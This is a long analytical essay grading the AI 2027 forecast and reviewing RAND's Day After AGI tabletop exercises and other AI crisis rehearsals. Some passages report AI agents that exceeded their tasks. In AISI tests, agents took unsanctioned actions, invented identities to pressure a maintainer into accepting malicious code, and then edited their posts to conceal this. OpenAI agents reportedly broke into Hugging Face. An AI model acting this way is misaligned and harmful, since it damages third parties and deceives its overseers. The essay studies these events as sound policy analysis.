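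OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the story the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI got there in October, after six months:

$$\frac{2 \text{ months}}{6 \text{ months}} \approx 0.33.$$

The benchmark has a fixed date, so the natural comparison is between the gains. The best score when the authors wrote was 72%. They expected it to rise by 13 points by the middle of the year, and it rose by 2.5:

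$$\frac{74.5 - 72}{85 - 72} \approx 0.19.$$

Multipliers over such short periods are sensitive to the exact dates used. Counting to the end of June instead of the beginning would raise the valuation multiplier to nearly 0.5. A company's official valuation also changes only when the company sells shares, so the date of a new valuation may reflect the timing of a deal more than the pace of AI.

The authors' overall figure was 58 to 66%, depending on whether they took the mean or the median. To get it, they first grouped the 15 predictions into categories and then averaged the categories. If they had averaged the 15 predictions directly, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. The gap arises because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which grew mostly as fast as in the story. Suppose those seven averaged exactly 1. For the mean of all 15 to be 0.75, the other eight must have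 averaged

$$\frac{15 \times 0.75 - 7 \times 1}{8} \approx 0.53.$$

Now suppose those eight fell evenly into four other categories. Computing power would then be one category in five, and the overall figure would drop to

$$\frac{1 + 4 \times 0.53}{5} \approx 0.62.$$

The median of the individual predictions, the eighth-highest of 15 values, is higher still because seven of the values are close to 1.

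AI 2027's authors had a sensible reason to group the predictions by category. They were fairly confident about how much computing power companies would buy but much less sure what AI would be able to do with it, so they didn't want computing power to dominate the result. Grouping also made their own scenario look less accurate, so the choice was not self-serving. But someone else could have chosen different categories and got a different result from the same data.

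### The wrong line on the graph

One measure, based on METR's tracking of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, has two multipliers because a graph the authors published in 2025 contained an error. The length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace that their 2025 model gave for a story like *AI 2027*, but at 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph. The mistaken line must therefore have shown progress about 1.6 times as fast as the model did (1.04 divided by 0.66 is 1.58).

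The 1.04 figure is better for judging the model itself, but 0.66 is fairer for judging what the authors told the public, because readers saw the graph.

The most important quantity in the scenario, how much AI speeds up AI research, is also the hardest to measure. The authors scored it as behind pace, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. In an Anthropic survey, by contrast, the company's technical staff typically said that AI had doubled their coding speed. Even if they were right, research as a whole would have sped up much less, because researchers still have to wait for computers to run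 their experiments.

### What a good grade for 2025 can tell us

The authors use the multiplier to adjust their forecast. In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, between about months 21 and 33 after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between months 32 and 51, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moves their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

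This method assumes that events are following the scenario's path at a constant fraction of its speed, which the 2025 results can't establish. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they based the 2025 and 2026 chapters heavily on extending existing trends. The scenario's distinctive claim, that advances in AI will speed up AI research itself and make progress accelerate sharply, applies to 2027. Someone who expected steady progress without that acceleration could have written much the same 2025 chapter and received similar grades.

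By August 2026 the authors had raised their estimate of the pace to roughly 70 to 90%. They had also dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the SWE-bench miss no longer lowered the result. Their largest error was now on a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI. They considered dropping that too, because AI doesn't improve faster when people care more about it. That is reasonable, but it is safer to decide what to count before the results come in.

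The August review also covered the chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", which its authors considered more of a miss. As far as they knew, China had not merged its AI projects or made computing power a national priority. But they judged that the best Chinese models were roughly six months behind, about the same as in the story.

Other graders might well disagree. A reader who had graded *AI 2027* himself in November 2025 said, after seeing the authors' result, that he would have put it at 75 to 80%. *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, shows how much a grade depends on which claims are checked. Nathan Delisle compared its numbers with public data a year later and found that they mostly held up, but the ones he could check were largely about inputs such as computing power, the same kind of prediction that raises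 the average for *AI 2027*. Aschenbrenner also expected a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and a grader who cared most about that prediction could not yet have judged it.

### Forecasts that moved later, then earlier

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, moved their AGI forecasts further past 2027 during 2025. In the AXRP interview, recorded early in 2026, Lifland said that Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030. Lifland's own forecasts had moved one to three years later, and his median for AGI was about 2035. Kokotajlo still gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

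The AI Futures Project then began to move its dates earlier again, introducing its April 2026 update with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In August the forecasts moved slightly earlier still, and Kokotajlo's median for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything was less than two and a half years away.

The August update estimated when AI will automate coding in three ways, based on the length of tasks AI can do, the speed-up programmers get from it, and AI companies' revenue. All three gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him more confident. But he chose the inputs to each method, and the update concedes that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

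They also clarified that their forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts more useful to an official deciding whether to intervene, but harder to score, because if a government slows AI down, AI that arrives later than predicted won't count against the forecasts.

Frequent revision is good forecasting practice, and the authors publish their changes. But readers of the original story are left with an old forecast, and far more people have heard of *AI 2027* than of the updates.

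### Critics of the model and of the plot

Most of the technical criticism concerned the forecast behind the story. The authors allowed for the possibility that the length of tasks AI can do would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

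$$5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + \dots = \frac{5}{1 - 0.9} = 50 \text{ months}.$$

AI could therefore do tasks of any length after about four years, even if it started with tasks that take a person one second. The blogger titotal criticized this assumption at length. Lifland told AXRP that he accepted some of titotal's points and adjusted the model, but he rejected titotal's view that such exercises have little value. He also said that another critic, Peter Johnson, had found problems earlier. Lifland and his co-authors have since acknowledged that people disagree strongly about this kind of growth and that it can change the predicted date enormously. This is one reason they added the other two methods.

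Other critics accepted the general picture but disputed the endings. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), praises the forecast but calls the race ending the only realistic path, because the slowdown ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, used to do research at MIRI, so the review comes from a sympathetic source.

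In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued that the AI's power to attack grows enormously in the story while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argued that a civilisation with the medicine of the story's 2029 should be much better than today's at detecting and stopping an engineered disease. This is a serious objection to the story's use of a biological weapon. It matters less to the wider argument, because *AI 2027* holds that humanity loses control by the end of 2027, when people have handed the important decisions to the AI.

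AI 2027 offered thousands of dollars in prizes to encourage critics to write rival scenarios. Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared, especially given how much attention AI 2027 received.

### A million visitors and a vice president

Kokotajlo and colleagues reported almost a million visitors to the AI 2027 website within a few weeks, and talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for a podcast, later wrote that more than a million people "read it" in the first few weeks, and by 2026 the podcast described the scenario as read by millions. Many visitors to a long web page don't finish it, so the number of readers is unknown.

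One of them was the US vice president, JD Vance. In a May 2025 interview, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, who had recently had Kokotajlo on his podcast, asked Vance about AI. Vance said he had "actually read the paper of the guy that you had on". Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then be "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

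This is better evidence of attention than most scenario writers can produce, because it comes from the reader himself, who had real power over AI policy, but it doesn't show that the scenario changed a decision. In February 2025, about seven weeks before the story came out, Vance had told an AI summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In the May interview, he expressed similar views by doubting a pause, and he named nothing he would do differently. Two months later the White House published *Winning the Race*, a plan to speed up American AI, which is close to the opposite of what AI 2027's authors wanted.

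Lifland believes *AI 2027* led many readers to see that AGI could arrive soon, and gave people who entered AI safety because of it a clearer picture of the danger than they would otherwise have had. Both effects are plausible, but there appears to be no reader survey to confirm them.

### Does the story feed a race?

Vance's answer illustrates a common objection to *AI 2027*, that it encourages the race it warns about. Most of the scenario's drama comes from competition with China, and only the American AI ever turns out to be safe. A reader could easily conclude that America has to win, and treat safety and victory as the same goal. If officials in both countries think this way, the scenario becomes partly self-fulfilling.

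AI 2027 says that it tries to predict events, not recommend them, and a footnote adds, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". Kokotajlo has also said that the story shows an incompetent government under the influence of company lobbyists, and that a competent one would act differently. The plot partly supports him, because winning doesn't save the Americans in the race ending, where their own AI helps to kill them.

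Officials in Washington were also worried about losing to China long before AI 2027 came out in April 2025, so the story can't have created that fear. Vance might have dismissed a pause outright if he had never read about an AI escaping control. Still, readers don't always take away what the authors intended. Vance read about a disastrous race and responded by asking whether China would stop, so he was plainly not persuaded to stop first. No official is publicly known to have funded or accelerated anything because of the story, so the worry that it sped up the race is plausible but undemonstrated.

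### Testing a policy by writing its success

The authors' next project was a story about what governments should do. They had come to think that many proposals sound sensible in the abstract but fail when someone tries to imagine them working. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a way to test a proposal by trying to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better and looking for where the story stops being plausible.

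Suppose a senator proposes a law requiring AI companies to report dangerous abilities to the government. In the story, the law passes in January. In March a company finds that a model it uses internally can break into banks, and reports this to an office of six people who have no power to stop anyone from using the model. By May the model has helped to build a more capable successor. To give the story a happy ending, the senator has to improve the proposal, either by giving the office some powers or by explaining why the report alone would change the company's behaviour.

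The authors had the same difficulty earlier with their slowdown ending, when they couldn't find a believable route to a long delay. Writing a story is a good way to find missing steps like these but a weak way to confirm that a policy will work. A skilled writer can make a bad policy succeed by giving it cooperative rivals and good luck, and one who can't make a policy succeed may not have thought of the right story. The test would be harder to pass if the policy's opponents chose what went wrong, as an opposing team does in a wargame.

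*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the project published in July 2026, is the most ambitious use of the method so far. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down and verify each other's compliance, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing another podcast interview with Kokotajlo, stress that it is a proposal, not a prediction. Its authors summarized it as "the least bad plan we currently know of".

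The plan mostly regulates what people may do with giant clusters of computers, and it requires research ideas to be public. One objection is that researchers might discover and publish a method so efficient that anyone could train a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Regulating the clusters would then do little good. The objection's seriousness depends on whether such a method exists, which the plan's success in one story can't show.

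The story also cannot show how likely anyone is to adopt the plan, because it begins with the plan's adoption. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo soon changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt it. No government has announced that it will follow the plan, but the plan addresses one criticism of *AI 2027* by showing readers a way for the two countries to stop racing.

### Before the Senate

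On 30 September 2026 Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee about rogue AI. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that the hearing focused mainly on an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In his spoken statement Kokotajlo said that about a thousand agents had taken part, that they knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and that companies could soon be running groups hundreds of times larger.

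He asked AI companies to be far more open, complaining that METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents and had been given six days on site. He also asked them to move computing power away from automating AI research. He said OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for AI research and development, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower share.

Kokotajlo's statement didn't mention *AI 2027*. The book-length story had made him famous, which may have helped get him invited, but the break-in is enough to explain why the senators wanted to discuss rogue agents that autumn. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, argued for making developers pay for damage their systems cause, which was not one of Kokotajlo's two requests. Senators also disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead, the question Vance had raised sixteen months earlier.

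Future influence will be easier to trace from the testimony than from Vance's reading, because Kokotajlo made specific requests to lawmakers on a known date. If Congress later limits the share of computing power that companies can use to automate research, investigators could compare the bill with his requests and ask its drafters where the idea came from.

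## RAND's Day After AGI exercises

In its Day After AGI exercises, RAND asks officials and analysts what they would advise the president to do on the day after an AI crisis. The exercises begin with the emergency and leave out the years of technical progress that fill most of *AI 2027*. By September 2026, RAND had been running them for well over a year.

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) say they think the effects of AGI could be so large, and are so hard to foresee in detail, that the US government probably can't deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises instead, which a government can at least plan for. RAND also calls the whole set of exercises Infinite Potential, and most of its reports on them share the title.

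### Two hours with the Principals Committee

In the standard version, 10 to 16 players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on national security. Each represents the interests of an assigned post but doesn't have to imitate the person who holds it. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. An expert briefs the group on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis. The players ask questions, discuss their aims and weigh the options that their imaginary staffs have prepared.

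In the second turn, the crisis gets worse or changes direction. The expert briefs the players again, they agree on what to recommend to the president, and the facilitator asks what they now think of their first response. In some sessions the players also look back for something that could have prevented the crisis.

RAND writes both turns beforehand, so the players' decisions in the first cannot change the second. The exercises also have no opposing team, unlike RAND's 2020 wargame with autonomous forces. They are tabletop exercises, although RAND often calls them games. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that technology and world politics are much as they are today, apart from any changes described in the briefing.

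Around October 2025, when RAND published its first report on the series, Rich Girven, who works on the exercises, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that averages about 13 or 14 players per run. RAND's web page *"Day After" AGI Games* now claims "hundreds" of simulations.

The exercise needs no preparation and takes two hours, which makes it easier to recruit busy officials and to repeat the same scenario with different people. But two hours split among 13 players is about nine minutes each, and briefings take up some of that. This is too little time to work out a detailed plan for shutting down a power grid, so the exercises mostly produce lists of things that players wish the government had.

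Notetakers record both what players ask for and what the discussion implies they need. RAND analysts then sort the notes into issues the players had to judge, capabilities they lacked and playbooks (prepared plans) that somebody should write. The analysts have a lot of room for interpretation when they identify implied needs, and readers of the reports usually can't tell these needs from explicit requests.

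### Robot Insurgency: 26 dead and no culprit

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with a varied group of players. It changed the scenario slightly between runs to sharpen the discussion.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
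| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| **Total** | **14** | **13** | **12** | **11** |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. In the third run, junior analysts made up three-quarters of the cabinet. Smith and colleagues wanted a wide range of backgrounds because nobody knows which expertise an AI crisis would require. That is sensible for collecting ideas, but a finding about "participants in all exercises" is weaker evidence than the same finding from four groups of experienced officials would be.

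The scenario starts in late 2025 or early 2026. A huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world but don't know who is responsible. The players still have to decide how to respond. Their options include military action against a suspected state and shutting down digital systems.

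Players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the incident an act of war and wanted to quickly head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed an AI agent acting on its own, they thought they would need China's help within days to lock down networks. A government would struggle to mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

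Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame. They proposed strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, cutting off data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they didn't know which machines were most at risk or whether the government could switch them off. Many belong to private companies, and some come from abroad. Fear of a second attack made players favour more aggressive action, even when it would be disruptive.

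### The second turn and what RAND concluded

A week later in the story, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. Nobody knows their goals, and they don't communicate.

All four groups wanted to attack the agents, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. They also wanted a back channel to China, set up long before any such crisis. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks needed to coordinate the response. In two groups, some players thought civilians might have to destroy infected machines, and others replied that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed.

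In their conclusions, published on 22 October 2025, Smith and colleagues put most weight on quickly identifying who is behind an attack. They also report that players wanted faster analysis of AI systems, sturdier infrastructure with backups, and a detailed response plan, but believed the United States had not done the thinking such a plan would need.

The finding about attribution is partly built into the exercise, since RAND withheld the culprit in the first turn and revealed it in the second. Players who had just spent an hour arguing about China were bound to say they wanted to know sooner. Their reason is more useful than the finding itself. They said that the best responses to different culprits exclude each other, and with invented numbers for the damage in each case, one can use that to estimate how much attribution is worth.

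| Response | China did it | A rogue AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Confront China | 20 | 100 |
| Cooperate with China | 60 | 30 |

If the two culprits are equally likely, confronting China costs 60 on average and cooperating costs 45, so the president should cooperate. A president who knew the culprit would always choose the better response, at an average cost of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(30) = 25.$$

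Knowing the answer is therefore worth 20. If waiting for it would lose more than that, it is better to act without it. In the scenario, the answer took a week, and the agents were everywhere by then.

RAND's report doesn't include a calculation like this. It describes options that players discussed but doesn't tally what each group recommended to the president or estimate what any of the capabilities would cost. Its plan for later runs is more promising. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players some of what the first groups asked for, such as rapid attribution, to see whether it helps. Comparing groups that have a capability with groups that don't, as Lin-Greenberg did with crewed planes and drones, would show far more about whether it helps than having a fifth group ask for it.

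### A moonshot, a virus and a jobs crisis

RAND ran the Two Moonshots exercise six times and described it in its first report, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Players first learn that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company tells Washington that it has passed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks for government support.

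Players had to judge whether either claim was technically believable, and wanted the government to be able to check such claims for itself. To help American companies, they often suggested capital investment, looser energy rules and access to government data, including classified data. Players more worried about falling behind China also wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those more worried about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

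People who debate AI policy were already divided along these lines, so the split among players may only have reflected the opinions they arrived with. If RAND had asked players for their opinions beforehand, it could have found out whether anyone changed sides.

China's progress is also the threat in Cyber Surprise, where China suddenly takes the lead. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of Viral Uplift, with 119 participants. In this exercise, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to design. It causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, and about whether AI changes biological threats fundamentally or only makes existing ones worse. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance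 and early warning. This would help in any pandemic, with or without AI, so it is a safe recommendation, but not a very surprising one so soon after Covid-19.

In Business and Civil Society, players act as leaders of companies and civil society organisations facing problems caused by AI (Society Speaks, *Infinite Potential*, 2026). RAND has combined its results with those of another scenario, Economic Crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 games of the two, played between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly all of them, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly, and the report concludes that this could overwhelm existing safety nets.

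That near-unanimity reflects what players feared after being told to imagine an economic crisis, so it is poor evidence about the labour market. RAND had a better reason to change the roles, because private companies do most of the frontier research and own most of the systems that would fail, as players in Robot Insurgency repeatedly found.

### European cabinets and a national champion

In July 2026 RAND published *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026), which reports the results of three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials acted as a cabinet. RAND's European branch developed the exercises with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models.

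In the crisis, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government funds and publicly backs the model's developer. In the first turn, the cabinet can put pressure on that developer. In the second, a rival releases an equally capable model with few safeguards and lets anyone download it, so the cabinet no longer has a developer it can pressure.

This is a cleverer dilemma than a rogue AI with no known motives, and officials who have defended a national champion would recognise it. The government would have to either act against the developer, and so admit that it had backed the wrong company, or rely on the developer's own assessment of how dangerous its model was.

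The officials wanted independent experts who could evaluate a model, a review of which national systems were most exposed, and ways to get information from developers. They suggested using public funding and government contracts as leverage. They also wanted agreements with other countries that could take effect quickly, because negotiating during the crisis was too slow. They found specific advice for the people most at risk more useful than general warnings or silence.

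The best finding came from watching the players rather than from their requests. The officials had no agreed threshold for when AI-enabled attacks become a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding. A ministry could set a threshold in advance with little effort, and could test whether it helps by timing how quickly officials respond in the next exercise.

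The published summary reports what officials discussed and prioritised. It doesn't include their feedback on the exercise or any measurement of whether they learned anything.

### Real agents on the live internet

Less than four weeks after that report came out, AISI had an AI incident of its own. It had been testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It had given the agents real internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off some of the developers' safety filters to see what the models could do. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

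According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates apply only to a hard test with filters off, and sometimes with faulty instructions that led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules.

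In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. An agent also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

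A break-in at Hugging Face also came to light that month. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how OpenAI's models, also during a cybersecurity test, used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get in. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't notice until after the FBI had been told.

| | Robot Insurgency | AISI's tests | Hugging Face |
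|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | AI agents that nobody controls, with unknown motives | AI agents trying to pass AISI's test | AI agents trying to pass OpenAI's test |
| Warning | Deaths, then a week before anyone confirms the cause | A security alert, about three days after the behaviour began | Reportedly none to OpenAI until after the FBI knew |
| Scale | 26 deaths and attacks worldwide | 19 actions, with no known real-world harm | A break-in at one company |

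The scenario was right that AI agents would attack computer systems without orders, and it was only about six months early. That was a bold premise to give former cabinet-level officials in spring 2025. But the scenario was wrong about almost everything that made it frightening. The real agents were just trying to finish the task. AISI knew immediately whose agents they were because they were running on its own machines, and it stopped all the tests within about an hour of the alert. None of the agents had escaped, since AISI had deliberately given them internet access.

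The capabilities that RAND's players asked for would have done little to help AISI, which decided afterwards that it needed tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and checks that the task is solvable. RAND's list doesn't cover how a laboratory should contain an agent during testing, probably because the players were acting as the cabinet, which would meet about a rogue agent only after the testers had missed their chance to contain it.

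Such incidents may not stay small, though. AISI warns that in several cases the agents failed only because people were vigilant. A busier maintainer might have approved the code. AISI also can't be sure how far the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

### A cyber surprise from American companies

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. They didn't name the affected methods. Both companies had planned to move to the newer standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

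This resembles Cyber Surprise in that AI suddenly produced an ability that could matter a great deal for national security, but two American companies gained it rather than China. The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose, so it had time to warn people before any known attack. A Chinese laboratory that made the same discovery would have had no reason to tell the US government, which might have first learned of it from a theft.

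The difference in scale is harder to judge. Weaknesses in widely used cryptography could in principle expose far more than any single attack, but only a few people know which systems are affected. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the problem promptly, but they are withholding the exact dates they discovered it, so outsiders can't check this claim.

The scenario's choice of China still seems defensible. The companies themselves stress that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too. It is not publicly known whether anyone in China has found the same weaknesses.

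In some ways Two Moonshots is the closer match. In its second turn, an American AI company comes to Washington with a technical claim that officials must evaluate quickly. That is roughly what happened, although the real companies brought a warning and the fictional one wanted help. Players asked for a way to verify such claims.

Officials did worse at explaining the news. On 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, it joined two other federal bodies in a statement that found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting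 warnings rattled markets. Two of the four Robot Insurgency groups had wanted prepared plans for talking to the public, and so had the European cabinets. Such plans may be the cheapest to provide of everything players asked for, but the government still didn't have them when it needed them.

### Who has used the findings?

The exercises reached people with some power to act, which most AI exercises have done less well. Players in Robot Insurgency included serving political appointees and civil servants, and RAND invited people from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. But no government office had commissioned the work, so officials who spent two hours playing roles such as secretary of state had no obligation to use the experience. RAND paid for the work from its own income and from gifts, including some from donors known for their concern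 about AI risk. RAND says the donors had no influence on the findings.

The clearest later use of the exercises has been inside RAND. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) drew on five RAND exercises, along with interviews and published research, to suggest how companies and civil society could make up for gaps in government action. This is some evidence that the exercises were useful, but two of the paper's three authors also wrote reports on the exercises.

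The exercises are only one basis for RAND's call for crisis plans. In material accompanying RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, a speaker also urges the government to prepare for contingencies such as a loss of control. If the government does write such a plan, it will be hard to tell whether the players' discussions contributed to it.

No public document appears to connect a finding from the series to an American plan, rule or budget. CISA's exercises, by contrast, contributed to a playbook that companies can adopt. The European exercises were better placed to influence government, because AISI, a government body, helped to create them. Yet AISI attributes its new testing rules to what its agents did in July, and doesn't mention rehearsing an AI crisis with three governments. CSIS also tried to reach people in power, running a comparable exercise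 in July 2026 with members of two committees of the House of Representatives.

### The companies' rehearsals and a thirty-year-old script

AI companies have begun to hold their own exercises. In October 2026, Axios reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event (Curi 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's scenarios "are not treated as inevitable" and help it prepare for a variety of circumstances. Anthropic declined to comment.

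The executives prepared more for the politics than for the emergency. They assumed that Democrats in Congress would move quickly to shut AI down, and Curi found that the planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress so that companies could shape the laws Congress would pursue after a disaster.

Sean Lawson's newsletter essay *The Day After 2* (2026) replied that cyber policy has followed this script for thirty years. In that script, catastrophe is certain, the public will panic, and the US government will act only afterwards unless the scenario frightens it into acting first. Journalists then treat serious people's worry as evidence of the danger. Lawson traces the name to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, and the method to RAND, which turned it into a planning technique in the early 1990s. In a 1996 RAND study, Iran launches devastating cyberattacks on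 its neighbours and the United States. When Lawson wrote thirty years later, the United States was at war with Iran, and he observed that cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

Lawson mainly attacks the companies, whose exercises he regards as sophisticated marketing aimed at Congress. But parts of the script he describes also appear in RAND's new series. Smith and colleagues expect policy to develop through crises, and players in two runs of Robot Insurgency worried about public panic. However, RAND calls AGI hypothetical, and Girven describes the aim as preparedness, not prediction. Lawson also accepts that planning for uncertain events is important and that some wargaming has become more rigorous.

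The best reply to him starts from his own evidence. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack were the same every year. The probability of getting through thirty years without one would be

$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.55 \quad \text{at 2\% a year, and} \quad 0.9^{30} \approx 0.04 \quad \text{at 10\% a year.}$$

Thirty years without a disaster are therefore strong evidence against the view that one was imminent throughout, but hardly any evidence against a risk of 2% a year. A 2% annual risk would still add up to 18% over the next decade, which is more than enough to justify holding some two-hour meetings.

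The risk may also be rising. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, agrees that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of what strategists expected. He identifies three characteristics that limited them and argues that AI is likely to change all three, though not equally. RAND published the paper, so it isn't an independent defence of RAND's exercises. The events of July 2026 are better support because they are independent of any scenario. Axios reported that OpenAI's models took hours to carry out an attack that would have taken a human hacker weeks.

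Lawson's criticism still applies to the companies' political planning and to anyone who cites an exercise as proof of danger. It applies much less to practical preparations that would help in a small incident as well as a large one, such as a list of whom to call or a tested way to switch off a machine. Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. If none has happened by October 2027, Lawson will have another example to support his criticism.

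## What the exercises foresaw, missed and changed

An exercise can easily be made to look prescient by choosing an event it happened to resemble. RAND's scenario about rogue agents seems far-sighted after the break-ins of July 2026, but few people would single it out if those break-ins hadn't happened. A surprise audit reduces this selection bias by checking exercises against one fixed list of events.

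For each development, only exercises published before it happened count. A development is *central* to an exercise if the story depends on it or the author keeps returning to it, *mentioned* if it comes up in passing, and *absent* otherwise. A wrong date or detail doesn't lower the mark, because the mark measures whether a reader would have had the idea in mind.

It is fair to mark something "absent" only for a text meant to describe the years in question. *What 2026 looks like* and *AI 2027* do this year by year, so they get full columns. The other exercises were mostly long-range reports, pictures of 2030, rehearsals of a task, or games known mainly from their organisers' summaries. They get credit in the text for what they raised. The marks for *AI 2027* cover the chapters up to October 2027, where the story splits into its two endings.

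The audit has serious flaws. Anyone who draws up the list of events in December 2026 already knows what happened, and two of the eight events concern one company, Anthropic. Adding the rogue agents of July 2026 to the list would give RAND a rating of "central". The audit also does not count false alarms, so the 2021 essay is not marked down for predicting a separate internet for conservatives.

Long scenarios have an advantage too. Suppose each event in a scenario has an independent 1% chance of resembling a given real development. The chance that at least one of them does is

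$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39 \quad \text{for 50 events, and} \quad 1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95 \quad \text{for 300.}$$

*AI 2027* is several times as long as the 2021 essay. Length alone is less likely to earn a scenario the "central" mark, because a story can depend on only a few things.

### Eight developments

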